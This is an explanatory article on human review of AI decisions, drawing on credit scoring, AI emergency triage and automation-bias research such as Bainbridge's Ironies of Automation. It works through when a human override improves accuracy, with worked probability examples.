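# Human review of AI decisions: catching errors one cannot fully judge, and answering for them

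## What is a human reviewer of AI decisions asked to do?

In human review of AI decisions (also called human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop"), a person, the reviewer, approves, changes or rejects what an AI system produces, before or after it takes effect. Lenders do this with credit scores, hospitals with triage advice and scan readings, and insurers and public agencies with claims. The organization that uses the system, such as a bank or hospital, is its deployer, and the company that builds it or puts it on the market is its provider. When a reviewer changes or rejects the system's output, this is called an override. In some fields the law requires a reviewer, as the European Union's AI Act does for the systems it classes as high-risk.

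A reviewer's work varies a good deal between workplaces. Two cases illustrate it, one involving a person who applies for credit and the other a patient who walks into an emergency department.

### A loan application

Most of what a loan officer cannot see in a scoring model is built in before anyone applies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, explains to its examiners how these models are developed in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter whose text dates from March 2007. A developer takes a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 whose accounts turned out well, 1,000 whose accounts turned out badly and about 750 whom the lender refused. The developer uses statistical analysis to find the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, such as past repayment, current debt, time at the present address and occupation, and assigns points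 to each. An applicant's score is the sum of these points.

When an application comes in, the lender compares its score with a cut-off, below which it does not lend. Some banks set score ranges in which the system approves or declines applications automatically, without a person seeing them. Some also set a range in which an officer reviews the application. The scoring chapter of the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) uses the term "low-side override" for approving an applicant who fails the system's criteria. An officer who declines an applicant the system would have passed is making a "high-side override", usually because of some damaging information.

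*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), based on interviews by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) with people involved in lending, describes the traffic light system German banks use for credit decisions. Green means approval, red means refusal, and only yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. The front-desk employee who talks to the customer can see the scores but has no authority to change a green or red result. Most of these systems still follow fixed if-then rules and do not learn from data, so they are a mild version of the problem.

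The analyst with a yellow file sees the score and the financial data, but often cannot see how the data are weighted. Vendors sometimes refuse to share a model's formulas, assumptions or code with the bank that buys it, and supply an outside party's validation report instead. Some of the employees HIIG interviewed did not know whether their bank used rules or AI. Some facts about an applicant are also never entered into the system. A business adviser described parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application by hand. The time an analyst can give such a file depends on the bank, and HIIG lists staff shortages and the bank's economic goals among the pressures on the decision.

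Bank examiners look for the signed application, proof of identity and evidence of the borrower's finances, and they sample the documents that support a bank's credit decisions. They pay more attention when a reviewer overrides the system than when the reviewer agrees with it. The FDIC wants banks to override sparingly because it reasons that frequent overrides defeat the purpose of having a cut-off. It also has examiners check that managers review the override reports.

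### A patient at triage

In many emergency departments, a nurse does triage, which means sorting arriving patients by urgency. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that three US emergency departments adopted. Several of the paper's authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher. The model uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to estimate three risks: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit them.

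The system converts those probabilities into a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it chooses between 3, 4 and 5 based on the probability of admission. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level on the screen, with reasons in plain language. The software generates these reasons from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. The nurse may assign that level or another. Patients at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast track for minor cases, so an error there can put a seriously ill person in the wrong queue.

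The nurse sees a list of reasons, but not the model's full working or the past patients it learned from. The nurse can also see whether the patient looks grey or is struggling to finish a sentence, which the model's inputs don't record. Triage nurses have 3 to 5 minutes to weigh complaints, vital signs and medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, so there is little time to reconcile the model's output with what they see.

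*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments that use a similar system. The nurse can accept, question or override the system's recommendation but remains responsible for the final triage level. Doctors do not routinely take part in the initial triage decision, so no senior colleague shares that responsibility.

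Disagreeing with the system can also make extra work for the nurse. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a 2018 prototype for chemical incidents in which the nurse gave a rationale only when departing from the system. This is a sensible way to collect explanations of overrides, but it makes agreeing the quicker option for a nurse with patients waiting, and it doesn't record why the nurse agreed.

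### Every case, flagged cases, appeals and overall performance

The triage nurse judges every patient, whereas the German risk analyst judges only the cases that the system flags as unclear. This saves a great deal of labour, but the analyst depends on the system to flag the right cases. If the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence, it shows a red or green light and the analyst never sees the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) against assuming that systems will hand over difficult cases. Many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own competence, and even one that registers high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case to a person.

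In an appeal, the affected person flags the decision. This gives the reviewer new information and someone arguing against the output, both of which are valuable. But appeals come from borrowers who were refused. People who received a loan they cannot repay have no reason to appeal, so reviewers hardly ever see that kind of error. Applicants also need some idea of what went wrong, and HIIG found that consumers often have little idea.

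A fourth job is to watch how the system performs across many cases. In an FDIC example, a bank expects 1 in 20 customers with a certain score to become bad accounts but finds that 5 in 20 do. No officer could discover this from a single file. The cause usually suspected is drift, a fall in a model's accuracy because new cases no longer resemble those used to build it. Whoever notices drift can have the model recalibrated or retrained, though the aggregate figures won't identify which of the 20 customers will default.

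*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines real-time oversight as correcting single outputs before they do harm. It distinguishes this from systemic oversight, which covers patterns over time, and from compliance oversight, in which staff enforce regulations and contracts. One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist, for example, might correct a report and later tell the developers that the same mistake keeps appearing. Problems arise when a deployer expects the person reviewing a single case to do the work of all the other roles too.

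### Why the reviewer often cannot tell

The most familiar obstacle is that the model is opaque. An officer who cannot see how it weighs its inputs cannot check whether it counted something twice or ignored something important, and can only compare the output with their own impression. The EDPS adds that reviewers who feel unqualified to challenge an output based on specialised data may defer to it.

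Even with the formula published, a loan officer would learn late or never whether a decision was right. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank consumers by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent over the following 24 months. An officer may wait two years to learn whether approving a doubtful applicant was a mistake, and will never learn whether refusing one was, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. Model developers have the same gap in their data. Since lending to all the refused applicants to find out would cost too much, developers fill the gap by "reject inferencing", which means making assumptions about how those applicants would have behaved.

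In a hospital, a nurse may see the outcome quickly but still learn little about how reliable the tool is. TechTarget reports a case from UMass Memorial Health, in Massachusetts, where a nurse disagreed with the tool about how ill a patient was and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The nurse concluded that the tool had picked up something, which may be true. But one dramatic case is very weak evidence of how often the tool is right, even though it may well influence many of the nurse's later decisions.

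The hardest obstacle is that the model may be better at the task than the reviewer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that many of these systems are built mainly to make better decisions than human experts. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors who don't see its output diagnose 80% of the same patients correctly.

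Suppose there are 1,000 such patients and, for simplicity, that the tool and the doctor err independently. The doctor is right and the tool wrong in 80 cases, and the tool is right and the doctor wrong in 180. Overriding the tool at every disagreement would therefore lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. The doctor improves on the tool only if more of the overrides fall among the 80 cases than among the 180, and a doctor's confidence in his or her own answer may be a poor guide to which group a case belongs to.

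Mount Sinai Health System in New York compared a model's predictions of hospital admission with those of more than 500 nurses over nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Combining the two did no better than the model alone. But predicting admission is a narrower task than judging who needs help first.

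A reviewer who performs worse than the system on average can still be useful. The caseworker in the parental-leave case, for example, had information the system lacked, and the best argument for human review rests on information of that kind. That argument is much weaker when the reviewer sees exactly the same data as the system.

### The four results of a review

An output is either wrong or correct, and the reviewer either overrides it or keeps it.

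| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Output wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **Output correct** | Correct output overturned | Correct output kept |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Neither means much without the other, because a reviewer who overrides everything has a detection rate of 100%.

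*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the reviewer's job as signal detection. This framework from psychology separates sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from the criterion, which is how suspicious the reviewer must be before acting. A raw count of overrides mixes the two. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate), where z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

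*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers were language models, not people, illustrates these measures with a detection rate of 99% and a false override rate of 58%. A reviewer with both rates would have a d′ of about 2.1. Given 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 100 of them wrong, this reviewer would catch 99 errors but overturn 522 correct decisions, leaving 523 wrong. A reviewer with the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, who needs stronger suspicion to override, might catch only 50 errors and overturn about 15 correct decisions, leaving 65 wrong. The first reviewer looks far more vigilant but leaves more than five times as many wrong decisions as there would be with no review.

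When there are more than two options, a reviewer can rightly reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one. If a patient belongs at level 2, a nurse who moves them from level 4 to level 3 has caught the error but not fixed it. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore separately counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects a wrong output and also identifies what was wrong with it. Labels such as "hit" vary between papers. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is the acceptance of correct advice that the person had at first disagreed with.

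Reviewers can miss errors through automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Complacency is checking a machine less when it has usually been right. Either can lead to a commission error, in which the reviewer follows a wrong output, as when a nurse sends a patient to the fast track because the system wrongly recommended level 4. Either can also lead to an omission error, in which the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no warning, as when an officer passes a forged payslip that the software did not flag. If reviewers accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one, even if the organisation has formally assigned a human to review decisions.

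None of this reduces the reviewer's responsibility. The nurse in Shanghai answers for the final level even if the information on the screen was not enough to judge it. Overriding the system is also risky, because it may turn out to have been right, and the EDPS notes that fear of this keeps some reviewers from intervening. UMass Memorial Health had to reassure its nurses and their union that nobody would get into trouble for an override. Gaube and colleagues think the most serious failure of badly designed oversight is that it can give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this job in automated industrial plants an impossible task.

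## What did industrial plants and cockpits show about monitoring machines?

People were supervising machines that mostly ran themselves long before any bank used an AI system, and psychologists have studied how well they do it since the 1940s. The best-known account of what goes wrong is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which examines the work left for the operator once a designer has automated as much as possible. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

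### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to do without one. But designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of trouble in running a plant. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.

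Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of watching the controls, an experienced operator may handle the process like a beginner. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than normal.

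Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Under manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to act immediately has no time for this.

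Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The monitoring therefore has to be done by an alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A completed review form may likewise not prove that anyone considered the decision.

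The last step led her to call the job impossible. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it more quickly than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. The person therefore can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why anyone should trust that judgement to reject the computer's answer.

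Bainbridge's argument casts serious doubt on whether people can check a computer's reasoning as it goes, but less doubt on whether they can catch some kinds of error. A loan officer doesn't need to understand a scoring formula to see that someone typed a yearly income into the monthly field. The argument also allows for reviewers who know something the computer doesn't, like the caseworker in the parental-leave case.

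She also thought monitoring was a bad job. It is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility, and it gives people no chance to build the skills that responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### The remedies and their difficulties

Bainbridge recommended alarms to make up for operators' poor monitoring, with further alarms to check the first ones where necessary. In a large plant, operators can't quickly find the right part of the plant without them. But too many flashing red lights confuse people. A screen that shows the correct range for each value doesn't help much either, since operators won't look at it if the system almost never fails. And if the computer can work out the correct range, it could do the checking itself.

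Another proposal was to make failures more frequent so that people stay alert. Bainbridge thought making the computer fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it.

To keep operators' manual skills from fading, Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need an expensive, realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Neither can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so trainers can only teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to think for themselves when the instructions didn't cover a problem. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the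 least practice on the job.

She argued that if a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them at a speed and by methods the person can follow. Otherwise an operator who disagrees can't trace where the disagreement begins. Methods a person can follow may not be the most efficient, in which case the company gives up some of the benefit it bought the computer for.

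She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault can hide it, because the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate. The system should therefore monitor unusual movements in the variables it controls, but this adds another automatic function to monitor. A credit model gives even less warning because a wrong score looks just like a right one.

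Bainbridge thought a system should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight can't do that. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

Having to check a computer can also worsen performance. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

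### Watching a quiet display

The half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth's research for the Royal Air Force. In his "clock test" of 1948, military personnel watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Noyes, in a short history of this research, writes that people did better with shorter spells of watching, breaks and feedback, and that amphetamines helped for a while.

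A 10 percent fall is a real loss, but it's much less than the impossibility Bainbridge describes. The decline also depends on the display. When 48 men watched simulated air traffic for two hours, their reactions slowed over time with 16 targets on the screen but not with four or eight. So tiredness from watching is a reason to limit shifts, but it probably isn't the main reason reviewers miss errors, since people can miss a great deal while wide awake and busy.

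### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a detailed account of what appears to be the first. Twenty-four adults kept a moving target centred with a joystick and transferred fuel between tanks. Meanwhile, a program monitored four meters and corrected any malfunction it detected. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key.

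The experiment lasted two hours, in 12 ten-minute blocks with 16 malfunctions each. For half of the participants, the program caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told all participants that the program wasn't completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

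The two groups didn't differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the people whose program varied caught significantly more of its misses. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the program's monitoring off. The constant group then improved but still didn't catch up.

The researchers think that people form a view of a consistent machine early and then stop revising it. More surprisingly, the constant group did about equally badly whether the program missed 2 of 16 malfunctions or 7 of 16. If that held generally, even a visibly poor system could make people complacent, as long as it was consistently poor. But the 24 participants were split into four subgroups of about six, which is too few to rule out a difference.

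The 1993 paper also reports that the effect disappeared when people had only the meters to watch. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. Participants were evidently able to monitor the program, but with two other jobs to do they gave it less attention than it needed. This suggests that the amount of other work a reviewer has could matter as much as the reviewer's diligence. A triage nurse with a full waiting room is in the position of the participants with several jobs, while a credit analyst with one file and a free hour is closer to those who had only the meters to watch.

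### Following a wrong instruction

An AI system that recommends a decision gives the operator something to disagree with, unlike a program that misses a fault. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested what happens when the recommendation is wrong. The participants were 80 students, though some later accounts describe them as flight crews. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) correctly reported that they were students, but still took the results as a warning about modern cockpits.

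*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each, tracking a target, watching gauges and pressing buttons as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

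The table gives the average number of correct responses per student. The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures in its column from the total.

| | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid's instruction wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though a reliable gauge or map on the same screen contradicted it. Across both kinds of failure, they handled an average of 5.6 of the 12 events correctly (47%). Students who had never had an aid handled nearly all of the same events correctly.

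Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it failed. They lost roughly four times as much from each failure as they gained from each correct prompt, so the aid would have had to fail on about one event in five before they were better off without it. That assumes they would have kept checking at the same rate, and they might well have checked more if it had failed more often. Whether automation bias does harm on balance therefore depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong, and an experiment that reported only the errors would be misleading.

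The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still failed to check it. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation between this feeling and following wrong instructions was 0.66. The students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so these results can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

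People can also follow a wrong instruction for different reasons. Some never look at the gauge that contradicts it, some see the reading and discount it, and some look at the gauge without taking in what it shows. More information on the screen might help the first group, but it does little for the other two, who have already looked at the correct reading.

### Professional pilots and second crew members

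Professionals have this problem as well as students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight data on screens, fly scenarios in which they could make the same two kinds of error. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study using two-pilot crews still found automation bias. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts show both automation bias and complacency, and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency.

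Adding a second person didn't help in the laboratory either. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Out of six opportunities for each kind of error, participants missed an average of 1.85 events and followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions. Telling people they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the instructions on the screen.

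Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 out of 6 with normal training to 2.59, but had no effect on the number of events they missed. This seems to conflict with the 2010 review, which says that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Both could be right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 2.59 out of 6 is still a lot. A manager shouldn't expect much from a reminder on the screen or a second signature, at least when both people are looking at the same machine's output.

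### Which skills fade

Bainbridge assumed that manual control would deteriorate without practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by turning off different parts of the automation while 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

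*Flying the Needles* (2016), by contrast, concluded that automation does erode fine motor skill. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach and found significant differences in accuracy between groups of captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets. Its sample was much larger than Casner's, but pilots in different ranks and fleets differ in more than recent practice, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of automation.

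The dispute about manual skills hardly matters for reviewers of AI decisions. Their work consists almost entirely of forming their own view of a situation and keeping it up to date, which are the skills Casner found fragile. This is a reason to expect that officers who only ever see finished scores will get worse at judging applicants, although a simulator study of 16 pilots is weak evidence about people in banks.

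### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and it climbed, lost speed and stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). A stall warning sounded. The crew never got the nose down long enough to recover, and within five minutes of losing the autopilot the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

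Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* calls the failure that disabled the autopilot minor. The cockpit voice recording shows how confused the crew were as they tried to fly the aircraft by hand, something they rarely did in mid-flight. They had little practice and no time to build up a picture of what was happening, and the task became harder just as they took over, which matches most of Bainbridge's account of a takeover.

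The accident also raises a problem that her remedies don't address. The autopilot did fail obviously, since the crew knew it had disconnected. They knew they had to act, but not what was wrong or what to do about it. A reviewer may be in much the same position when an AI system flags a case as uncertain and passes it on. But one accident can't show how often crews fail, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way and landed safely.

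### If monitoring is so hard, why did flying get safer?

Aviation has automated heavily and become much safer, which seems to count against Bainbridge's argument. Human Factors 101 says automated flight systems have contributed to significant improvements in safety. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, agrees that automation improves safety overall but finds that too little manual flying experience contributed to several incidents and accidents.

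Bainbridge argued that automating a process doesn't necessarily remove its difficulties, and that dealing with them takes even more ingenuity than ordinary automation does. The objection would refute a stronger claim, which she didn't make, that automation makes flying more dangerous. We also can't tell from the safety record how much of the gain comes from people watching the machines and how much from the machines doing the work well.

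A calculation with invented numbers shows how different those shares can be. If people working alone get 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a machine gets 10 wrong, switching to the machine removes 40 errors before any review. A reviewer with a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 0.2% then corrects 5 errors and adds about 2, assuming that every override of a wrong output produces the right answer. That leaves about 7 errors, so review accounts for about 3 of the 43 errors avoided.

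In general, if the machine is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the reviewer has a detection rate *d* and a false override rate *f*, the share of wrong decisions after review is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Review reduces errors only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. With *p* at 1%, the detection rate has to be more than 99 times the false override rate. If the reviewer in the example wrongly overrode 1% of correct outputs instead of 0.2%, there would be about 15 errors after review, more than with no review. As machines improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly override.

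Skitka's students fit this pattern, since they did better with the aid while catching fewer than half of its failures. But pilots' monitoring can still matter, because some errors are more serious than others, and catching one may save everyone on board. When a crew notices a wrong altitude setting and corrects it, the flight ends normally and never enters the accident statistics. Engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training also improved over the same decades. Accident rates alone can't show whether monitoring deserves a large or small part of the credit for safer flying, and they certainly don't show that adding a human monitor to some other automated system will make it safe.

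### Are people the weak part?

Those uncounted corrections are central to Hollnagel and Dekker's (2024) criticism of the whole field in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. They argue that human-factors researchers have treated people as faulty machines since the field began, seeing variation in how people work as a liability and trying to reduce it through training, procedures, design and automation. But designers can't foresee every condition, and systems keep working because people adapt to whatever the design left out.

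One of their examples comes from a 1996 study of operating theatres by Richard Cook and David Woods. A new monitoring system made it hard for anaesthetic teams to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so staff worked out an elaborate way to rearrange the display and repeated it before every operation. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. A compliance auditor might have recorded the rearrangement as a deviation from the intended set-up, but staff couldn't have done their job without it.

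Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and the crews didn't know about the software that pushed the nose down, so they had no chance to learn to deal with it. On this view, blaming the pilots for reacting badly means judging them against an imaginary worker who follows the rules until something unexpected happens and then becomes creative on demand.

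The criticism of the experiments is fair in one respect. They had fixed correct answers and a display that was always right, so participants could match the correct response or fall short of it, but never improve on the design. The experiments measured how people miss a machine's errors, but couldn't measure how often people rescue a system from a situation its designers overlooked. Hollnagel and Dekker don't measure that either, since their evidence is a set of cases chosen to make the point. The criticism doesn't fit Bainbridge very well, because she began by attacking the designer who wants to eliminate the operator, and the critics borrow their idea of irony from her.

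A lender that counts every override of the score as human error will train its officers to stop making useful overrides too, including those based on something the applicant said that the form has no field for.

### From the cockpit to the case file

Pilots have advantages that loan officers mostly lack. Instructors can test them in a simulator on faults with known solutions. A bank could test its officers on old files in the same way, but only on loans it made. Pilots also have instruments that can contradict the automation. In Skitka's experiments the gauges were always right, but students still followed the automation when the two conflicted. An officer can compare a score with payslips and bank statements, but these don't show whether the applicant will repay.

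The speed of feedback differs just as much. In the Parasuraman experiments, a correct response immediately returned the pointer to the centre of the meter, whereas a loan officer may wait two years to learn whether a loan went bad. It is hard to see how anyone could learn how much to trust a machine from feedback that slow.

In other ways, reviewing loan files is easier than monitoring a cockpit. A file can wait until tomorrow, so a lender can easily stop the process, as Bainbridge recommended, while an aircraft can't stop in flight. She thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, which helps the credit analyst more than the triage nurse. Errors are also more common in lending than in autopilots. If 1 in 20 approved borrowers defaults, an officer who sees 20 such files a day will come across an average of one future default a day.

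The vigilance research therefore applies only partly to this work. The findings about divided attention apply better, especially to emergency departments. Bainbridge's last point may apply more strongly here than in the plants she described. Her operators could at least see the temperature rise if the computer got it wrong. A loan officer who doubts a score can often check it only against their own judgement of the applicant, and the bank may have bought the model because it considered that judgement less accurate.

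## Can a reviewer catch errors in decisions they could not have made?

A loan officer who predicts repayment less well than the scoring model can still improve the bank's decisions, depending on which outputs the officer overrides. Basic probability theory gives the exact conditions for the simple case of a yes-or-no decision in which overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one.

### When an override helps

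If keeping a wrong output is as harmful as overturning a correct one, the reviewer should override the AI only when it is more likely wrong than right. The reviewer should judge this from everything they know, including the AI's output and its past accuracy. A loan officer's own belief that an applicant will probably repay isn't enough to override a model that predicts default, because the model's prediction is also evidence about the applicant and may be stronger than the officer's.

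An AI system might be right in 95% of cases, and a reviewer working without it in 80%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong on the AI's errors than on any other case. In 1,000 cases, both would then be right in 760, only the AI in 190, only the reviewer in 40, and neither in 10. They would disagree in 230 cases, and the reviewer would be right in 40 of those, about 17%. A reviewer who overrode the system at every disagreement would therefore be wrong about five times out of six.

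The same result follows from the odds of each being right, which are 19 to 1 for the AI and 4 to 1 for the reviewer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds are 19 to 4 that it is the AI. The reviewer's overrides correct more errors than they introduce only if the reviewer is more than 95% accurate on the kind of case in dispute. Review cannot catch the 10 cases that both get wrong, since the reviewer agrees with the AI and has no reason to look again.

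With more than two options, the reviewer's alternative also has to be more likely right than the AI's answer. Say the AI assigns a patient to level 4, and a nurse thinks there is a 60% chance that this is wrong, split equally between levels 2 and 3. Level 4, at 40%, is still the best guess if all mistakes are equally bad.

### Confidence, shared errors and private information

The reviewer's 80% accuracy is an average, and nobody is equally accurate on every case. Suppose the reviewer feels certain in 250 of 1,000 cases and is right in 99% of those. The reviewer and the AI disagree in about 15 of the 250, and the reviewer is right in about 12 of those 15. Overriding the AI only in those 15 cases raises overall accuracy from 95% to 96%. So a reviewer who is much less accurate than the AI on average can still help by overriding it only when certain.

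This works only if the reviewer's certainty is justified and the errors really are independent. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves how much depends on knowing whether the errors are independent. It deals with yes-or-no classification by calibrated judges, meaning that of the cases to which they give a 70% chance, 70% turn out that way. A rule for combining two such judges that never does worse than the less accurate one must essentially always defer to the same judge, except when the other is completely certain, which a loan officer can hardly ever be. To do better, a bank has to know how often its officers are right when the model is wrong, and it can't work that out from the separate accuracy rates of the officers and the model.

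People and AI systems often make the same mistakes. A well-forged payslip can mislead both the officer and the model. In the table, the AI stays at 95% and the reviewer at 80%, and only the number of errors they share changes.

| Cases both get wrong, per 1,000 | Disagreements | Reviewer right | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 10 (independent errors) | 230 | 40 | 17% |
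| 30 | 190 | 20 | 11% |
| 50 | 150 | 0 | 0% |

Even a reviewer who shares none of the AI's errors is right in only one out of five disagreements with it, so the reviewer still needs some way to tell which disagreements those are.

In practice, people's errors seem to overlap with the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* analysed ten data sets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. Where one person and the AI disagreed, the researchers looked at how a second person had judged the same case without seeing the AI's answer. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but against it in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) also found that people and the AI largely made the same types of mistakes, which limited the benefit of showing people how confident the AI was.

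Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's forecasting errors were positively correlated with those of large language models. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. A second AI model may also share the first one's errors.

Byun and Wilder also work out what this means for a person who doesn't know how good the AI is. Such a person can be sure of improving on their own forecasts by giving the AI's some weight only if

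*γ* < *δ* × *n*.

Here *γ* is the highest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, *δ* is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variance in the person's own signal that is noise. If the errors are negatively correlated, *γ* is below zero and any useful AI passes. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI has to be, or the worse the person. Byun and Wilder see that as a step towards automation, because the person then relies on the AI mainly to make up for their weakness.

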